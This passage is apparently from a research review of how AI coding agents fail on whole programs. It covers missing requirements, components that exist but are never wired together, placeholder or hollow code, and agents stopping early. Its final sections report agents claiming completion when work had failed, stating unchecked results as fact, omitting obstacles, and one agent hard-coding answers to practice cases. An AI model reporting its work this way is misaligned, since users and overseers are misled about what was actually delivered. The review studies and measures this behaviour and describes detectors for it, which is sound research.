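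| GPT-5.6 Luna | Could ask questions | 49% | 82.7% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Complete requirements | 75% | 93.2% | 93.1% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Initial request only | 5% | 36.0% | 35.1% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Could ask questions | 39% | 77.8% | 73.2% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Complete requirements | 71% | 91.1% | 96.2% |

For GPT-5.6 Luna, asking questions raised the share of complete programs by 43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 33 to 53), and complete requirements raised it by another 26 points (14 to 37). For GLM-5.3 Flash, asking questions raised the share by 34 points (25 to 43), and complete requirements raised it by another 32 points (20 to 43).

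Of the specification experiments on whole programs described here, this one found the largest effects. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of the nine models in the main comparison, completed 67% of the programs when it had to ask questions. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 75% with the full requirements, although it cost about 2% as much per task as GPT-6 Astra in the main comparison. The difference in completion rates could be due to chance, but complete information clearly made a much cheaper model competitive. The researchers did not give GPT-6 Astra the full requirements.

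Part of the gain probably came from interface details. The tests depend on how the program starts, which inputs it accepts and what form its outputs take. An agent with only the initial request might build a useful feature that the tests cannot reach, so the 6% and 5% scores probably understate what those programs could do. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of missing interface details from that of missing business rules, such as which cancellations qualify for a refund.

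The agents also stopped asking questions too soon. There was no limit on the number of questions, but by the end of the conversation the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the initially hidden requirements, depending on the model. These figures exclude conversations of unusual length. An agent can't ask about a requirement it doesn't suspect exists, but it can ask broader questions or check its understanding of the whole job before starting.

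Agents completed fewer programs when they could ask more questions while coding. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 26% of the programs, compared with 49% when it asked all its questions first. GLM-5.3 Flash's rate fell from 39% to 13%. Both models also answered the questions about requirements less accurately. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that the agents mixed up old assumptions with new answers, but they did not test this. The agents may also have started coding before they had asked enough.

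### Knowing a requirement and building it

To find out whether an agent had understood the client, the researchers copied the state of each conversation into two separate runs. The agent built the program in one run and answered questions about the requirements in the other, so its answers could not influence the code. The benchmark has 512 requirements, each with its own question and tests.

When a model answered correctly, its code met the requirement 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 34% to 68% after an incorrect answer. Understanding a requirement therefore makes correct code more likely but doesn't guarantee it. For each model, between 6.1% and 7.8% of all requirements had a correct answer but failing code.

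GPT-6 Astra's code failed 11.1% of the requirements, including about 7.6% that the model had answered questions about correctly. About two thirds of its failures were therefore on requirements that it could explain, compared with about one third for GPT-5.6 Luna. Asking the client better questions would do little to prevent most of GPT-6 Astra's remaining failures.

GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, correctly answered that the program should reject badly formed historical data but accept an empty history. Its code converted every input to a list before checking it, so an empty dictionary, which the program should have rejected, became an empty list and passed the check. This is an ordinary bug in a feature that exists, so failing code after a correct answer doesn't always mean that the agent forgot a requirement.

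Asking about a requirement directly draws attention to it, which may also have helped the models answer correctly. An agent building a program has to remember the requirement unprompted, so a model could answer correctly in one run and overlook the same requirement in the other. The design cannot distinguish such an oversight from a coding mistake, though the agents' records might. Another limitation is that GPT-5.6 Luna both played the client and graded the answers, although people checked a sample of the grades.

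### Design detail and exact names

A specification can also leave out how the parts of a program should fit together. Ding and Stevens (2026), in *Stdlib or Third-Party?*, used language models to build 44 Python modules, most of them replacements for popular libraries. A developer wrote a contract for each module, and the models wrote the code and fixed it over several rounds. The researchers then tried tests from human authors that the models had not seen:

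| Module | Held-out tests passed | What the specification left open |
|---|---|---|
| `yaml` | 67 of 67 | Very little, since the interface was tightly specified |
| `dotenv` | 53 of 56 | Some unusual cases |
| `markdown` | 80 of 110 | Ambiguous and extended syntax |
| `retry` | 7 of 36 | Parameter names, types and ways of using the module |
| `filelock` | 0 of 13 | The same |

Ding and Stevens conclude that the specification mattered more than the choice of model. They write that adding detail to a contract helped more than switching to a stronger model, but give no figures for that comparison. Their results are consistent with the conclusion, but this was not a controlled trial. YAML is a standard format with plenty of public documentation and code, so a model might do well on it even with a loose contract.

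The `retry` and `filelock` modules met their own contracts but failed because the tests expected a different interface, so the low scores also don't mean that features were missing. For 33 of 40 modules, the tests tried to import names that the specification did not state. This would still be a real problem for a customer whose existing code stopped working with the new module. But the remedy is to state the names in the specification, because a model that chose other names has not ignored a requirement.

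He and colleagues found that providing method names alone is not enough either. Given a list of the required method names, DeepSeek-R1 used 91% of them, but only 73% of the class names matched. None of the seven models passed all the tests for any of the Java projects. Code skeletons, which specify both method and class names, helped far more.

The requirements in this benchmark are short, averaging about 316 words per project, but serious design mistakes still occurred. One design, for reviewing academic papers, explicitly stated that the same user could be an author, a reviewer and a co-chair. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B turned these roles into three separate types of user, so nobody could hold more than one.

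### Do technical details hide the goal?

RealBench suggests that models build the wrong features because technical details in long prompts hide a system's main goals. He et al. similarly think that class diagrams can act "as interference rather than a guide". Their best evidence is that five of the seven models produced code that compiled less often with class diagrams than with a plain list of method names. GPT-4o mini's compilation rate was 87% with the list and 68% with the diagrams.

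This is evidence that the diagrams caused problems, but ones that had little to do with the goal. Some programs failed to compile because the model, in turning a diagram into Java, had not imported Java's date type or had left out a routine method for reading a value. The programs with class diagrams also passed all their tests at least as often as those with only the names, although both rates were close to zero.

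An added requirement can make a model worse at its main task, though the better evidence for this comes from outside programming. Kutomanov describes a 2026 experiment by Mittal in which requirements about the form of an answer reduced one model's accuracy on arithmetic problems from 93% to 27%. In the Python experiment by Harada and colleagues, however, style rules had little effect on whether the functions worked.

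The results for whole programs mostly count against this explanation. In SWE-Clar, complete requirements gave the models more to read but greatly improved the programs. Results in RealBench got worse when the researchers removed the class diagrams. Claude Opus 5 also completed about two thirds of the programs in E2E-SWE from specifications several pages long. The extra text in all three cases contained useful information, so its benefits could have outweighed some harm from length. But these results would be hard to explain if ordinary technical detail regularly hid the goal from current models.

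The idea has little support as a general explanation for missing features, though it may still be right for some older models or for documents full of irrelevant detail. Missing information explains more of the failures when a request is incomplete. Neither explains why GPT-6 Astra did not build some requirements that it could describe correctly.

### A direct test of the explanation

A direct test would keep the requirements fixed and change only the text around them. For the booking program, every version would contain the same eight requirements in the same words, along with the names and addresses that the tests need. The versions could differ as follows:

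1. The requirements alone.
2. The requirements among several pages of technical background, such as how file storage works and why the company chose its web framework.
3. The requirements among the same number of words about the company's history.
4. The second version with a one-sentence statement of the program's purpose repeated at the end.

None of the added text would change what the program must do. If length alone causes omissions, the second and third versions should lead to the same number of them. If technical detail hides the goal, the second should lead to more omissions than the third, and the fourth should lead to fewer than the second. To separate the effect of length from that of the number of requirements, researchers could repeat the experiment with 20 and 80 requirements while keeping the total number of words the same.

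Graders should mark each requested feature as absent, incomplete, wrong or working. They should also list any features that nobody requested, which would reveal functional misalignment. A test pass rate alone would not distinguish missing features from ordinary bugs.

A language model could help with the grading, but its judgments would need checking because it could miss the omissions that the experiment is meant to detect. When Harada and colleagues had GPT-4o judge texts against ten rules, it rated 65.7% of the texts as following every rule. A program that checked the rules directly put the figure at 21.3%.

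The experiment would also need to be fairly large. With 100 tasks, the confidence intervals in SWE-Clar extended about 10 points either side of the estimate. An experiment of that size can detect the effect of omitting half the requirements but could easily miss a five-point effect of irrelevant text. Halving the margin would take about four times as many tasks. Each version should also be tested in several paraphrases, because Pan and colleagues found that rewording alone can shift a score.

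## Code analysis: components that exist but do not connect

An agent given a complete specification can write every component but leave some unconnected. *Static analysis*, in which a tool examines code without running it, is one way to find these gaps.

Some failed connections are much easier to notice than others. A circular import, like the one in RealBench, can stop a program from starting. A missing setting, such as a database address, usually causes a crash when the program first needs it. Mismatched names or data formats cause problems only when one component uses the other. For example, the storage component may save a booking's `start` while the weekly report looks for `start_time`. A component that no other code calls causes no error.

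### A finished class that nothing uses

Here is an invented, cut-down version of the booking program:

```python
# report.py
class WeeklyReport:
    def hours(self, bookings: list[dict]) -> dict[str, int]:
        totals: dict[str, int] = {}
        for b in bookings:
            length = b["end"] - b["start"]
            totals[b["room"]] = totals.get(b["room"], 0) + length
        return totals

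# booking.py
bookings: list[dict] = []

def clashes(room: str, start: int, end: int) -> bool:
    return any(b["room"] == room and start < b["end"] and b["start"] < end
               for b in bookings)

def book(room: str, start: int, end: int) -> str:
    if clashes(room, start, end):
        return "Refused"
    bookings.append({"room": room, "start": start, "end": end})
    return "Booked"

# main.py
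from booking import book

def main() -> None:
    while True:
        room, start, end = input("Room, start, end: ").split()
        print(book(room, int(start), int(end)))

main()

# test_report.py
from report import WeeklyReport

def test_hours() -> None:
    week = [{"room": "Blue", "start": 9, "end": 11}]
    assert WeeklyReport().hours(week) == {"Blue": 2}
```

Nobody can see a weekly report, because `main` only takes bookings and never uses `WeeklyReport`. The class correctly adds up the hours for each room, and its test passes. A type checker, which compares the declared type of each value with how the code uses it, reports no errors because an unused class breaks no type rule. A test coverage tool would report full line coverage for `hours`, because the test runs every line of it.

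A reachability check finds the problem. The first step is to build a *call graph*, which records the functions that each function calls. The graph leaves out the tests, since otherwise `test_hours` would count as a user of the report. The check then starts at the entry point, the function that runs when the program starts, and marks everything that it calls. It does the same for each newly marked function until there are none left:

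| Function examined | What it calls | Marked as reachable |
|---|---|---|
| `main` | `book` | `main`, `book` |
| `book` | `clashes` | `main`, `book`, `clashes` |
| `clashes` | No other function in the program | `main`, `book`, `clashes` |

The only function left over is `WeeklyReport.hours`. Someone then has to compare the leftovers with the specification, because an old helper function that nobody needs would be harmless. `WeeklyReport.hours` implements a stated requirement, so this is an integration failure.

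The check can also raise false alarms. Many web frameworks call a function when a user visits a certain address, and some programs choose a function by name while running. An analysis that misses these calls will list working code as unreachable.

Reachability checks can also miss real failures, because code can run without having any effect. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Computation or Merely Naming?*, audited 25 modules of an agent system, documented under names such as "causal reasoning". In 18 modules, the computed value never reached the system's output, and none of the other seven influenced which steps the system took. One method for broadcasting information contained only `pass`. Another module calculated seven results that no other code read. To find such faults, an analyst has to trace each value to the output, in addition to tracing calls. The paper does not say whether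 a language model wrote the modules, so the audit shows a limit of reachability checks, not how often models make this mistake.

### The Patchwork study

In *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code*, Mothukuri and Parizi (2026) built a set of detectors for code that looks correct by itself but does not fit the rest of its project. They took 60 tasks from ten established Python and TypeScript projects and had two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write 336 changes. Each prompt contained the task alone or the task with a few files from the same folder, ten similar files, or the files known to be relevant.

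The detectors reported 67 failures, in 42 of the 336 changes. Mothukuri and Parizi then ran the detectors on 43 public repositories that people had built with AI tools:

| Category | Meaning | Generated changes | Public repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource coherence | A file or data field does not exist, or a function sometimes fails to return the promised value | 29 | 270 |
| Cross-file contracts | Two files disagree about names, formats or setup | 18 | 5 |
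| Configuration | Code reads a setting that the project never declares | 12 | 148 |
| Dependency hallucination | Code imports an outside package that the project does not declare or that does not exist | 3 | 474 |
| Phantom internal API | Code calls an internal function that does not exist or takes different inputs | 3 | 177 |
| Symbol resolution | A name does not lead to any definition | 2 | 62 |
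| Control flow | Code can never run, or a loop can never end | 0 | 16 |
| Security structure | A page lacks the login check that similar pages have | 0 | 0 |

Type checkers caught two of the 67 failures. Test runs, security scanners and searches for suspicious text caught none, so 65 (97%) escaped all the usual checks. The 67 include only failures that the new detectors found, and Mothukuri and Parizi do not estimate how many the detectors missed.

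The cross-file contract detector is the one most relevant to unconnected components. Part of it deals with *middleware*, which is code that handles web requests before they reach a page, for example to check that the user has logged in. Its main steps are:

1. For each piece of middleware that the project registers, report it as disconnected if no file that defines pages imports it.
2. Report it as a duplicate if the project registers it more than once.
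3. For each call between files, compare the fields that one component provides with the fields that the other reads. Report any field that the second component reads and the first does not provide.

The third step would catch the mismatch between `start` and `start_time`, but no step would catch the unused `WeeklyReport`. The control-flow detector's reachability search starts at the top of each function and stays inside it, so it cannot detect whether the rest of the program ever calls that function.

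The evidence on false alarms is incomplete. Mothukuri and Parizi checked all 20 findings in the configuration, dependency, phantom API and symbol categories by hand and confirmed every one. For the other two categories, which contain the remaining 47 findings, they repeatedly adjusted the detectors to remove false alarms but did not report a final error rate. Taken literally, the first contract rule would flag some correct programs, because many frameworks apply middleware to every page once the main file registers it.

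More context in the prompt did not reduce the number of failures. There were about 8 findings per 100 changes when the prompt contained only the task, and 25 when it also contained the relevant files. The comparison is uneven because Mothukuri and Parizi tried 24 of the tasks only with GPT-4o and the two shorter kinds of prompt. Still, including the relevant files was clearly not enough to prevent these failures. Only configuration failures did not occur when the prompt included those files.

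The public repositories had 1,152 findings, spread over 35 of the 43 projects, but this total is hard to interpret because the paper reports no manual check of the findings. The dependency detector relies on a Python package having the same name in code as in the public catalogue, but some names differ. PyYAML, for example, is imported as `yaml`. Developers tend to keep settings files out of public repositories because they contain passwords, so a setting that seems undeclared may exist on the computer that runs the program. Only five findings were cross-file contract violations, which is weak evidence that components in these projects often fail to connect.

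Both models in the study are now old. In the first round of labels for the newer BOBA runs, Cuadron and Gupta found that integration errors ranged from 4% of failures for Claude Opus 5.5 to 11% for Claude Opus 4.8.

### Contract-Coding: unused managers and mismatched methods

The Patchwork study examined changes to existing projects. In *Contract-Coding*, Lin, Zhao and Shi (2026) had several tools build five games from short requests and then read the code of the failed programs. The largest game was a roguelike (a type of dungeon game) with at least 15 files.

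Trae, a commercial coding tool, sometimes wrote a complete `StateManager` class that the main game loop never created or called. Its drawing code also often failed to read the game state, so the window looked right but stayed frozen. Trae still scored 95% for dependencies in the roguelike game. The paper's formula for links between files counts imports that lead to an existing file and name, so an unused class does not lower the score.

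In 20% of the failures from Google's Gemini Studio, modules written early and late in the process had mismatched method signatures (the names and inputs of methods). In another 20%, the tool built the wrong kind of game, such as a grid puzzle, an error called functional misalignment. ChatDev wrote import lines that referred to subfolders but saved every file in one folder. Its testing stage identified the resulting error, but the agent kept rewriting the import lines instead of creating the missing folders. MetaGPT often created all the right files but left important ones nearly empty.

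Lin and colleagues address this problem by having agents define the connections before writing any code. One agent turns the request into a shared document, the contract, that lists every file with its classes, data fields, method signatures and dependencies. A second agent checks the contract for gaps. Other agents then write the files in parallel, each working from the whole contract without seeing the others' code. An auditing program compares the results with the contract and creates a new task for any missing component. If a signature differs, an agent must either correct the code or formally change the contract.

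In one game, the collision-detection code relied on players having a width and height, but the player code stored only a position and health. A reviewing agent noticed the mismatch, added the two missing fields to the contract and sent the player code back for repair.

The table gives average scores over ten runs. Human reviewers judged whether each game started, responded to input and followed its rules.

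| System | Gomoku | Plane Battle | City Sim | Snake++ | Roguelike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 70% | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| OpenHands | 100% | 90% | 63% | 50% | 30% |
| Trae | 70% | 80% | 85% | 65% | 47% |
| Gemini Studio | 100% | 100% | 87% | 83% | 63% |
| Contract-Coding | 100% | 100% | 87% | 80% | 47% |

(The paper's detailed results give Trae 93% on City Sim and 90% on Snake++, which would put it ahead of Contract-Coding on both.)

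The fairest comparison is between Contract-Coding and OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, because both ran on GPT-4o. Contract-Coding did much better on the three larger games. Gemini Studio led on the roguelike, but this is not evidence against Contract-Coding's method because the commercial tools used newer models.

Lin and colleagues also tested the system without the contract. The score fell from 100% to 65% on Plane Battle and from 100% to 85% on Gomoku, and only 82% of the planned tasks had matching code. Some of the contract's benefit therefore came from its list of what to build, in addition to the agreed interfaces. They ran this test only on the two simplest games, where connecting components is easiest.

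On the roguelike, Contract-Coding scored 90% for starting, 20% for responding to input and 30% for following the rules. Lin and colleagues describe the remaining failures as local logic errors within a sound structure. But components that never exchange information could also produce these scores, and the paper does not give enough detail to rule this out.

### Endpoints that exist and services that work

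*RepoGenesis* (Peng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference between code that exists and code that works in 30 web services, 22 in Python and 8 in Java. The researchers searched the generated code for the line that sets up each required *endpoint*, an address where a service accepts a particular kind of request, such as creating a user. They then tried to start the service and ran tests on it from the outside.

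These results are for the Python services, and all five systems used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first three systems are commercial coding tools, and the other two are open-source agent frameworks.

| System | Endpoints present in the code | Services that started | Services that passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 69.57% | 95.45% | 23.67% |
| Cursor | 73.91% | 68.18% | 22.15% |
| Antigravity | 60.00% | 13.64% | 19.17% |
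| Qwen-Agent | 60.50% | 17.00% | 12.65% |
| MetaGPT | 73.04% | 13.00% | 2.85% |

The first column counts single endpoints and the last counts whole services, so the gap between them does not mean that most of the endpoints were broken. MetaGPT wrote slightly more of the endpoints than Copilot with the same model, but Copilot delivered about eight times as many complete services, so counting only endpoints would have wrongly ranked MetaGPT higher.

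Antigravity's figures are odd because a service that does not start cannot pass its tests. The two columns probably come from different runs, so small differences between them are unreliable.

Peng and colleagues also labelled 277 failures, attributing 50.2% to inconsistencies between files, 26.0% to poor overall structure and 23.8% to problems with outside packages. In Java, inconsistencies between files made up only 29.1%, perhaps because the Java compiler rejects many mismatches that Python allows until the code runs. Their labels include no category for ordinary logic errors, so they cannot show what share of all failures came from poor connections.

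### When separate agents write the parts

Teams of agents are useful for testing these explanations because each agent may know little about the code it has to connect with. In *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), two agents each add one feature to the same project, and the evaluators merge their work. In each of the 652 tasks, the features are designed to be compatible but may interfere. Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features.

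Letting the agents send each other messages reduced conflicting edits but did not significantly raise the success rate. Khatua and colleagues found that agents often agreed on who would edit which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided up the lines but never discussed which values their code should use.

The researchers read the records of 50 failures to find the causes. In 42%, one agent had clearly explained its work and the other acted as if that work did not exist. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. For example, one agent promised to add a check at particular lines of the code and later reported it done, but the merged version did not contain it. The other 26% came from poor communication, such as unanswered questions.

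Newer models still have this problem. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents on tasks whose results had to work together. In a simplified example, one agent writes a lookup function that returns a list, while the other writes code that expects a dictionary. The two changes merge without conflict, but the program fails. A single Claude Opus 4.8 agent with both tasks succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 57% for two agents that did not know about each other. When both tasks required changes to the same code, the rate fell from 62% to 16%. The agents usually passed the tests for their own tasks. Letting them communicate recovered only a small part of the loss.

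Better organisation can help more than an open message channel. *Relic* (2026) describes a system for organising teams of agents and reports results for Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 CooperBench tasks. A single agent completed 26 tasks, two agents without the system completed 13, and two agents using it completed 28. The difference between 26 and 28 is too small to show that teams do better than one agent.

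These benchmarks choose tasks that are likely to interfere, so their failure rates are weak evidence about everyday projects. In *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, Xia, Wu and Park (2026) tested both constructed tasks and real changes, counting a failure only if each change passed the tests alone and the combination did not. This happened in 97% of runs on tasks constructed around 12 functions from Django, a Python web framework, but in one of 834 runs on 417 pairs of real Django changes. Developers had already reviewed and merged the real changes, and may have removed most conflicts in the process.

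In the constructed tasks, a message describing the other agent's finished change rescued 82% of runs, so many of those failures came from missing information about the other component. A similar problem can occur within a single job when a main agent divides up the work. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes a case in which Kimi Code, a coding agent, assigned a library and its tests to different sub-agents without a complete description of the interface. The first combined test run had nine failures, which the main agent had to fix.

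### Drift and incomplete tests

Lin and colleagues think Gemini Studio's mismatched signatures came from drift, in which a model gradually loses track of its earlier decisions during a long generation. The mismatches between early and late modules fit this explanation, and a contract that keeps the decisions in view seems to help. But the experiment without the contract removed the list of components as well as the agreed interfaces, so it does not isolate the effect of drift.

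Mismatches also occur without a long generation. Mediratta and colleagues' paired agents wrote mismatched interfaces because neither had seen the other's code. In the Patchwork study, GPT-4o broke contracts between files while writing single changes. If drift were an important cause, mismatches between two files should be more common when the model writes more code after the first file and before the second. Researchers could test this by having a model write the same files in different orders, but none of these studies did so.

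Incomplete testing better explains why these faults remain in the finished program. When Mediratta and colleagues let a single Claude Opus 4.8 agent debug its work with the benchmark's own tests, its success rate rose from 86% to 100% on tasks with a shared interface and from 62% to 98% on tasks that changed the same code. Those tests checked the combined result, but they also showed the agent exactly what behaviour the evaluators expected, so some of the improvement may have come from extra information about the requirements.

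Agents often write tests that replace real components with *mocks*, such as a fake database that always returns the same booking. These tests can miss faulty connections because they can pass even if the real component uses different names or returns data in another format. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 and found that 36% of agents' test commits added mocks, compared with 26% of other test commits. They did not measure how often mocks hid faults, and mocks are a normal part of testing.

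*GameSWE* (2026), which tests agents on modifications to real games, describes faults that tests would miss if they called the new functions directly without loading them into the game. For example, agents often wrote code for interfaces that they assumed the game had. GPT-6 Astra's repair of one modification passed 18 of 19 tests. The remaining fault involved an object saved before the player switched on an option, and it appeared only when the game ran the whole sequence of events.

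An agent that finds a fault may still be unable to fix it, as ChatDev's import errors showed. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 recent models on adding features to existing projects over several stages. Giving the agents reports of failed requirements raised the share of completed tasks from 51.6% to 64.1%. But when a stage failed its checks, the agents got it fully correct within two more attempts only 15.4% of the time, and 20.9% of successful repairs to a single requirement left another requirement unmet.

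## Placeholders, early stopping and false reports of completion

A coding agent usually decides when a program is finished, so it can deliver a program with unfinished parts that its own tests missed. The customer then often relies on the agent's final message, in which the agent may report that everything works.

### The "lazy" GPT-4 Turbo of 2023

Complaints about placeholder code became widespread in November 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo. Semafor reported that a startup founder asked for about 50 lines of code and received a few examples to use as a template for the rest. Digital Trends described a developer who asked for the game Pong and found placeholders and to-do notes in the code, which the model kept inserting even when told not to.

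On 8 December, OpenAI (2023) acknowledged the complaints on X. It wrote that it had not updated the model since 11 November, that the change "certainly isn't intentional", and that it was looking into a fix. CIO Dive also quoted the company as saying that different training runs can produce noticeably different models, even from the same data. This could explain why a new model behaves differently from the one it replaces, but not why a model would get worse without an update. Some users may just have started noticing a habit the model had from the start.

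*Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy*, a report on the coding tool Aider, tested GPT-4 Turbo on 89 Python tasks designed to provoke it into leaving placeholders instead of code. Each task required the model to reorganise existing code, and in 12 of them it left comments such as "…add logic here…". When the model had to write its changes as unified diffs, a format that lists the lines to remove and add, it did this about a third as often. The model and the tasks were the same, so in many cases it must have been able to write the missing code.

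In January 2024, OpenAI released a new version intended to reduce "laziness". The Decoder noted that OpenAI did not explain what it had fixed. In February, Nagpaul (2024) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, considered ChatGPT "much less lazy" than before.

Obvious placeholders have since become a smaller part of the problem. In E2EDevBench, with models from 2025, they made up 6.4% of unmet requirements. This may be because agents now run the code they write, and a comment in place of a function body often causes an immediate error.

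### Code that looks complete but does no work

A program can also contain full-length functions that achieve nothing. Wang, Qian and colleagues call these "hollow runtimes" in AgentSWE, where coding agents build or extend other AI agents. Of 33 agents that received new features, 28 had at least one requested capability that was missing, never used or only partly implemented.

These failures can be silent. One program made 53 calls through its new code, and the product it belonged to rejected all of them, but the run still counted as valid. Another program had to produce five kinds of output but left four empty on every hidden test case.

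Reading the code did little to identify such programs. A language model graded the source code of 50 agents built from scratch, without running them. Excluding agents built by Qwen3.6, the weakest builder, those that later scored zero in use averaged 44.2 out of 100 for their code, while the others averaged 45.8.

In the most extreme example, Qwen3.6 had to build an agent that answers questions about databases. Given two sample cases to practise on, it wrote a 2,073-line script that recognised phrases from those cases and ran queries written specially for them. Its practice score rose from 38 to 99 before ending at 96. The script failed all six hidden cases, and in five of them it stopped within about a hundredth of a second because it did not recognise the request. It had no more general ability than a placeholder, but a search for "TODO" or empty functions would not have revealed this.

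These builders do not include the strongest models of late 2026, so the rates may be lower now.

### Failing agents usually stop with time left

In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) tested nine newer models on 69 long projects. Each project is a chain of 5 to 15 requests, and the agent starts each one from the code it left after the previous one. In one project, the agent writes an interpreter for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua, then upgrades it release by release to version 5.5. Each request, or step, has a time limit of two to four hours and counts as passed only if the code passes every check.

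Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 56.8% of the steps but completing every step of a project in only 18.5% of attempts. These scores are consistent with the higher ones for mid-sized programs because the steps are much larger. For example, the reference solution for the first step of one project is about 37,000 lines long.

Only 12% of failed steps ran to within five minutes of the time limit. For six of the nine models, the typical failed step used between 24% and 37% of the available time, leaving well over an hour unused. But Qwen 3.8 Max and MiMo 2.6 Pro often ran to the limit.

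The researchers then had Claude Opus 5.5 classify the final messages from a sample of 2,157 steps, without telling it which model had written them or whether the step had passed. When it classified 209 of the steps again, the labels agreed 94.5% of the time. The failed steps ended as follows:

| How the agent ended a failed step | Share |
|---|---|
| Reported completion and named no shortcoming | 52% |
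| Named a failing check or missing feature and stopped anyway | 26% |
| Gave no final report | 19% |
| Gave the time limit as a reason for stopping | 3% |

Agents that named a problem and stopped typically had 66 minutes left. Some may have tried to fix the problem and run out of ideas, since knowing about a fault is often not enough to repair it. In Cuadron and Gupta's study, agents fixed fewer than half of their failures after learning that verification had failed.

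It is also unclear how much the unused time would have helped. When a model passed a step in one attempt and failed it in another, the two sessions lasted about equally long, with a median ratio of 1.05. Zeng, Liu and Lin conclude that the agents' judgement of when they are done limits them more than the time limit does. That fits the early stops but may not apply to every kind of work. In SWE-Marathon, running out of time was the main cause of 31.4% of failures.

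### What a report of completion tells the reader

An agent that reports completion without naming a shortcoming has given a clean report. Agents gave clean reports in 73% of the steps that passed and 52% of those that failed. Overall, 65% of steps failed, so 1,000 steps would divide roughly like this:

| | Passed | Failed | Total | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean report | 256 | 338 | 594 | 57% |
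| Any other ending | 94 | 312 | 406 | 77% |
| All steps | 350 | 650 | 1,000 | 65% |

Before reading the report, a customer could put the chance that the step had passed at 35%. A clean report raises that to 43%. A clean report is only 1.4 times as likely after a success as after a failure (73% versus 52%), and a ratio of 1 would mean that it gave no information. The other endings are slightly more useful as a warning, because 77% of those steps failed.

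The value of a clean report depends on the model. The ratio in the last column comes from the same calculation, applied to the failure rates of each model:

| Model | All steps that failed | Steps that failed after a clean report | Failed steps in which the agent admitted a gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43% | 26% | 68% | 2.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51% | 38% | 52% | 1.7 |
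| Grok 4.7 | 86% | 82% | 37% or less | 1.3 |
| All nine models | 65% | 57% | 26% | 1.4 |

The two Claude models reported gaps much more often than the other models, each of which did so in at most 37% of its failed steps. The Claude models' reports that mention no gaps are therefore more informative, but even for Opus 5.5 about a quarter of these reports were wrong.

A program may be nearly finished when an agent wrongly reports that it is complete. In a project to rebuild a tool for the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, each step has about 1,000 to 3,800 test cases, and one failed case fails the step. About a fifth of the benchmark's steps ask the agent to speed up existing code, and these steps fail unless the code becomes faster than the reference solution. An agent can truthfully report that it made the code faster and still fail. These steps are too few to account for most of the failures,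 but the 57% measures how often completion reports precede a failed grade, and some of those reports may contain no false statement.

### False claims in real development work

To find errors in agents' reports, researchers have to compare each claim with the agent's log. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) does this with SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. The developers work on public projects and agreed to share their logs.

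They began with cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. They could classify 339 such claims, some of which belong to more than one category:

| Kind of claim | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated what the work achieved | 235 | 69.3% |
| Misreported an action, a quantity or the result of a check | 45 | 13.3% |
| Gave an unsupported cause or an incorrect technical rule | 42 | 12.4% |
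| Credited work or evidence to the wrong file, version or source | 28 | 8.3% |

Overstated completeness was the largest subtype, with 110 claims. In each, the agent claimed that a whole task was done when an identifiable part was missing. One user wanted a drop-down list instead of a text box for choosing a domain. The agent changed one form and the code behind it, built the program successfully and reported, "All changes are in place". But the separate controls for adding and editing entries on the same page still used text boxes. The successful build could not have revealed this requirement error.

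In another 56 claims, the agent treated an intermediate result as proof that a feature worked. One agent had to fix errors about missing database tables. It added calls to a setup routine and reported, without checking, that the tables would now exist. But the routine discarded every command it was supposed to run because each one began with a comment, so the user saw the same errors after restarting the server.

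These proportions describe mistakes that users noticed and agents admitted, so they may not match the mistakes in all reports. To better estimate how common false claims are, Yang, He and colleagues sampled 435 other reports, whether or not anyone had complained about them. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%), and more than one in 100 of those. The 37% counts any such claim, including a wrong number of files in an otherwise finished job, so it doesn't measure how many reports hid unfinished work.

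They also built a detector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare a report with the log of the work before it. On 2,356 claims from the sampled reports, the detector found 87% of the unfaithful ones, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When simply asked to look for unfaithful claims, the same model found 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. By calculation from these rates, the sample contained about 480 unfaithful claims, and the detector missed about 60 of them and raised about 40 false alarms. In one correct alarm, an agent had reported "infinite scroll" when the page had a "Load more" button.

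The accuracy may be lower elsewhere, because all the reports came from public projects. The researchers also note that their annotations could share errors with the detector. A tool that checks claims also has trouble detecting omissions, because if an agent truthfully describes seven features and never mentions the eighth, its report may contain no false claim.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra, in two tests, to omit from their reports an obstacle that had blocked the work, such as a missing file. Adding instructions to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, made these omissions much less common.

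### When reports contradict the agent's own records

Wang, Qian and colleagues used a stricter standard in AgentSWE. They counted a report as unsupported only if it conflicted with the agent's own log, the delivered files or feedback the agent had already received. Failing the hidden cases did not count, because the agent had never seen them.

By this standard, 9 of the 40 reports that claimed completion were unsupported, compared with none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. Admissions of failure therefore appear more trustworthy than claims of success, although the sample of 21 is small enough that the true rate of unsupported admissions could be as high as about 13%.

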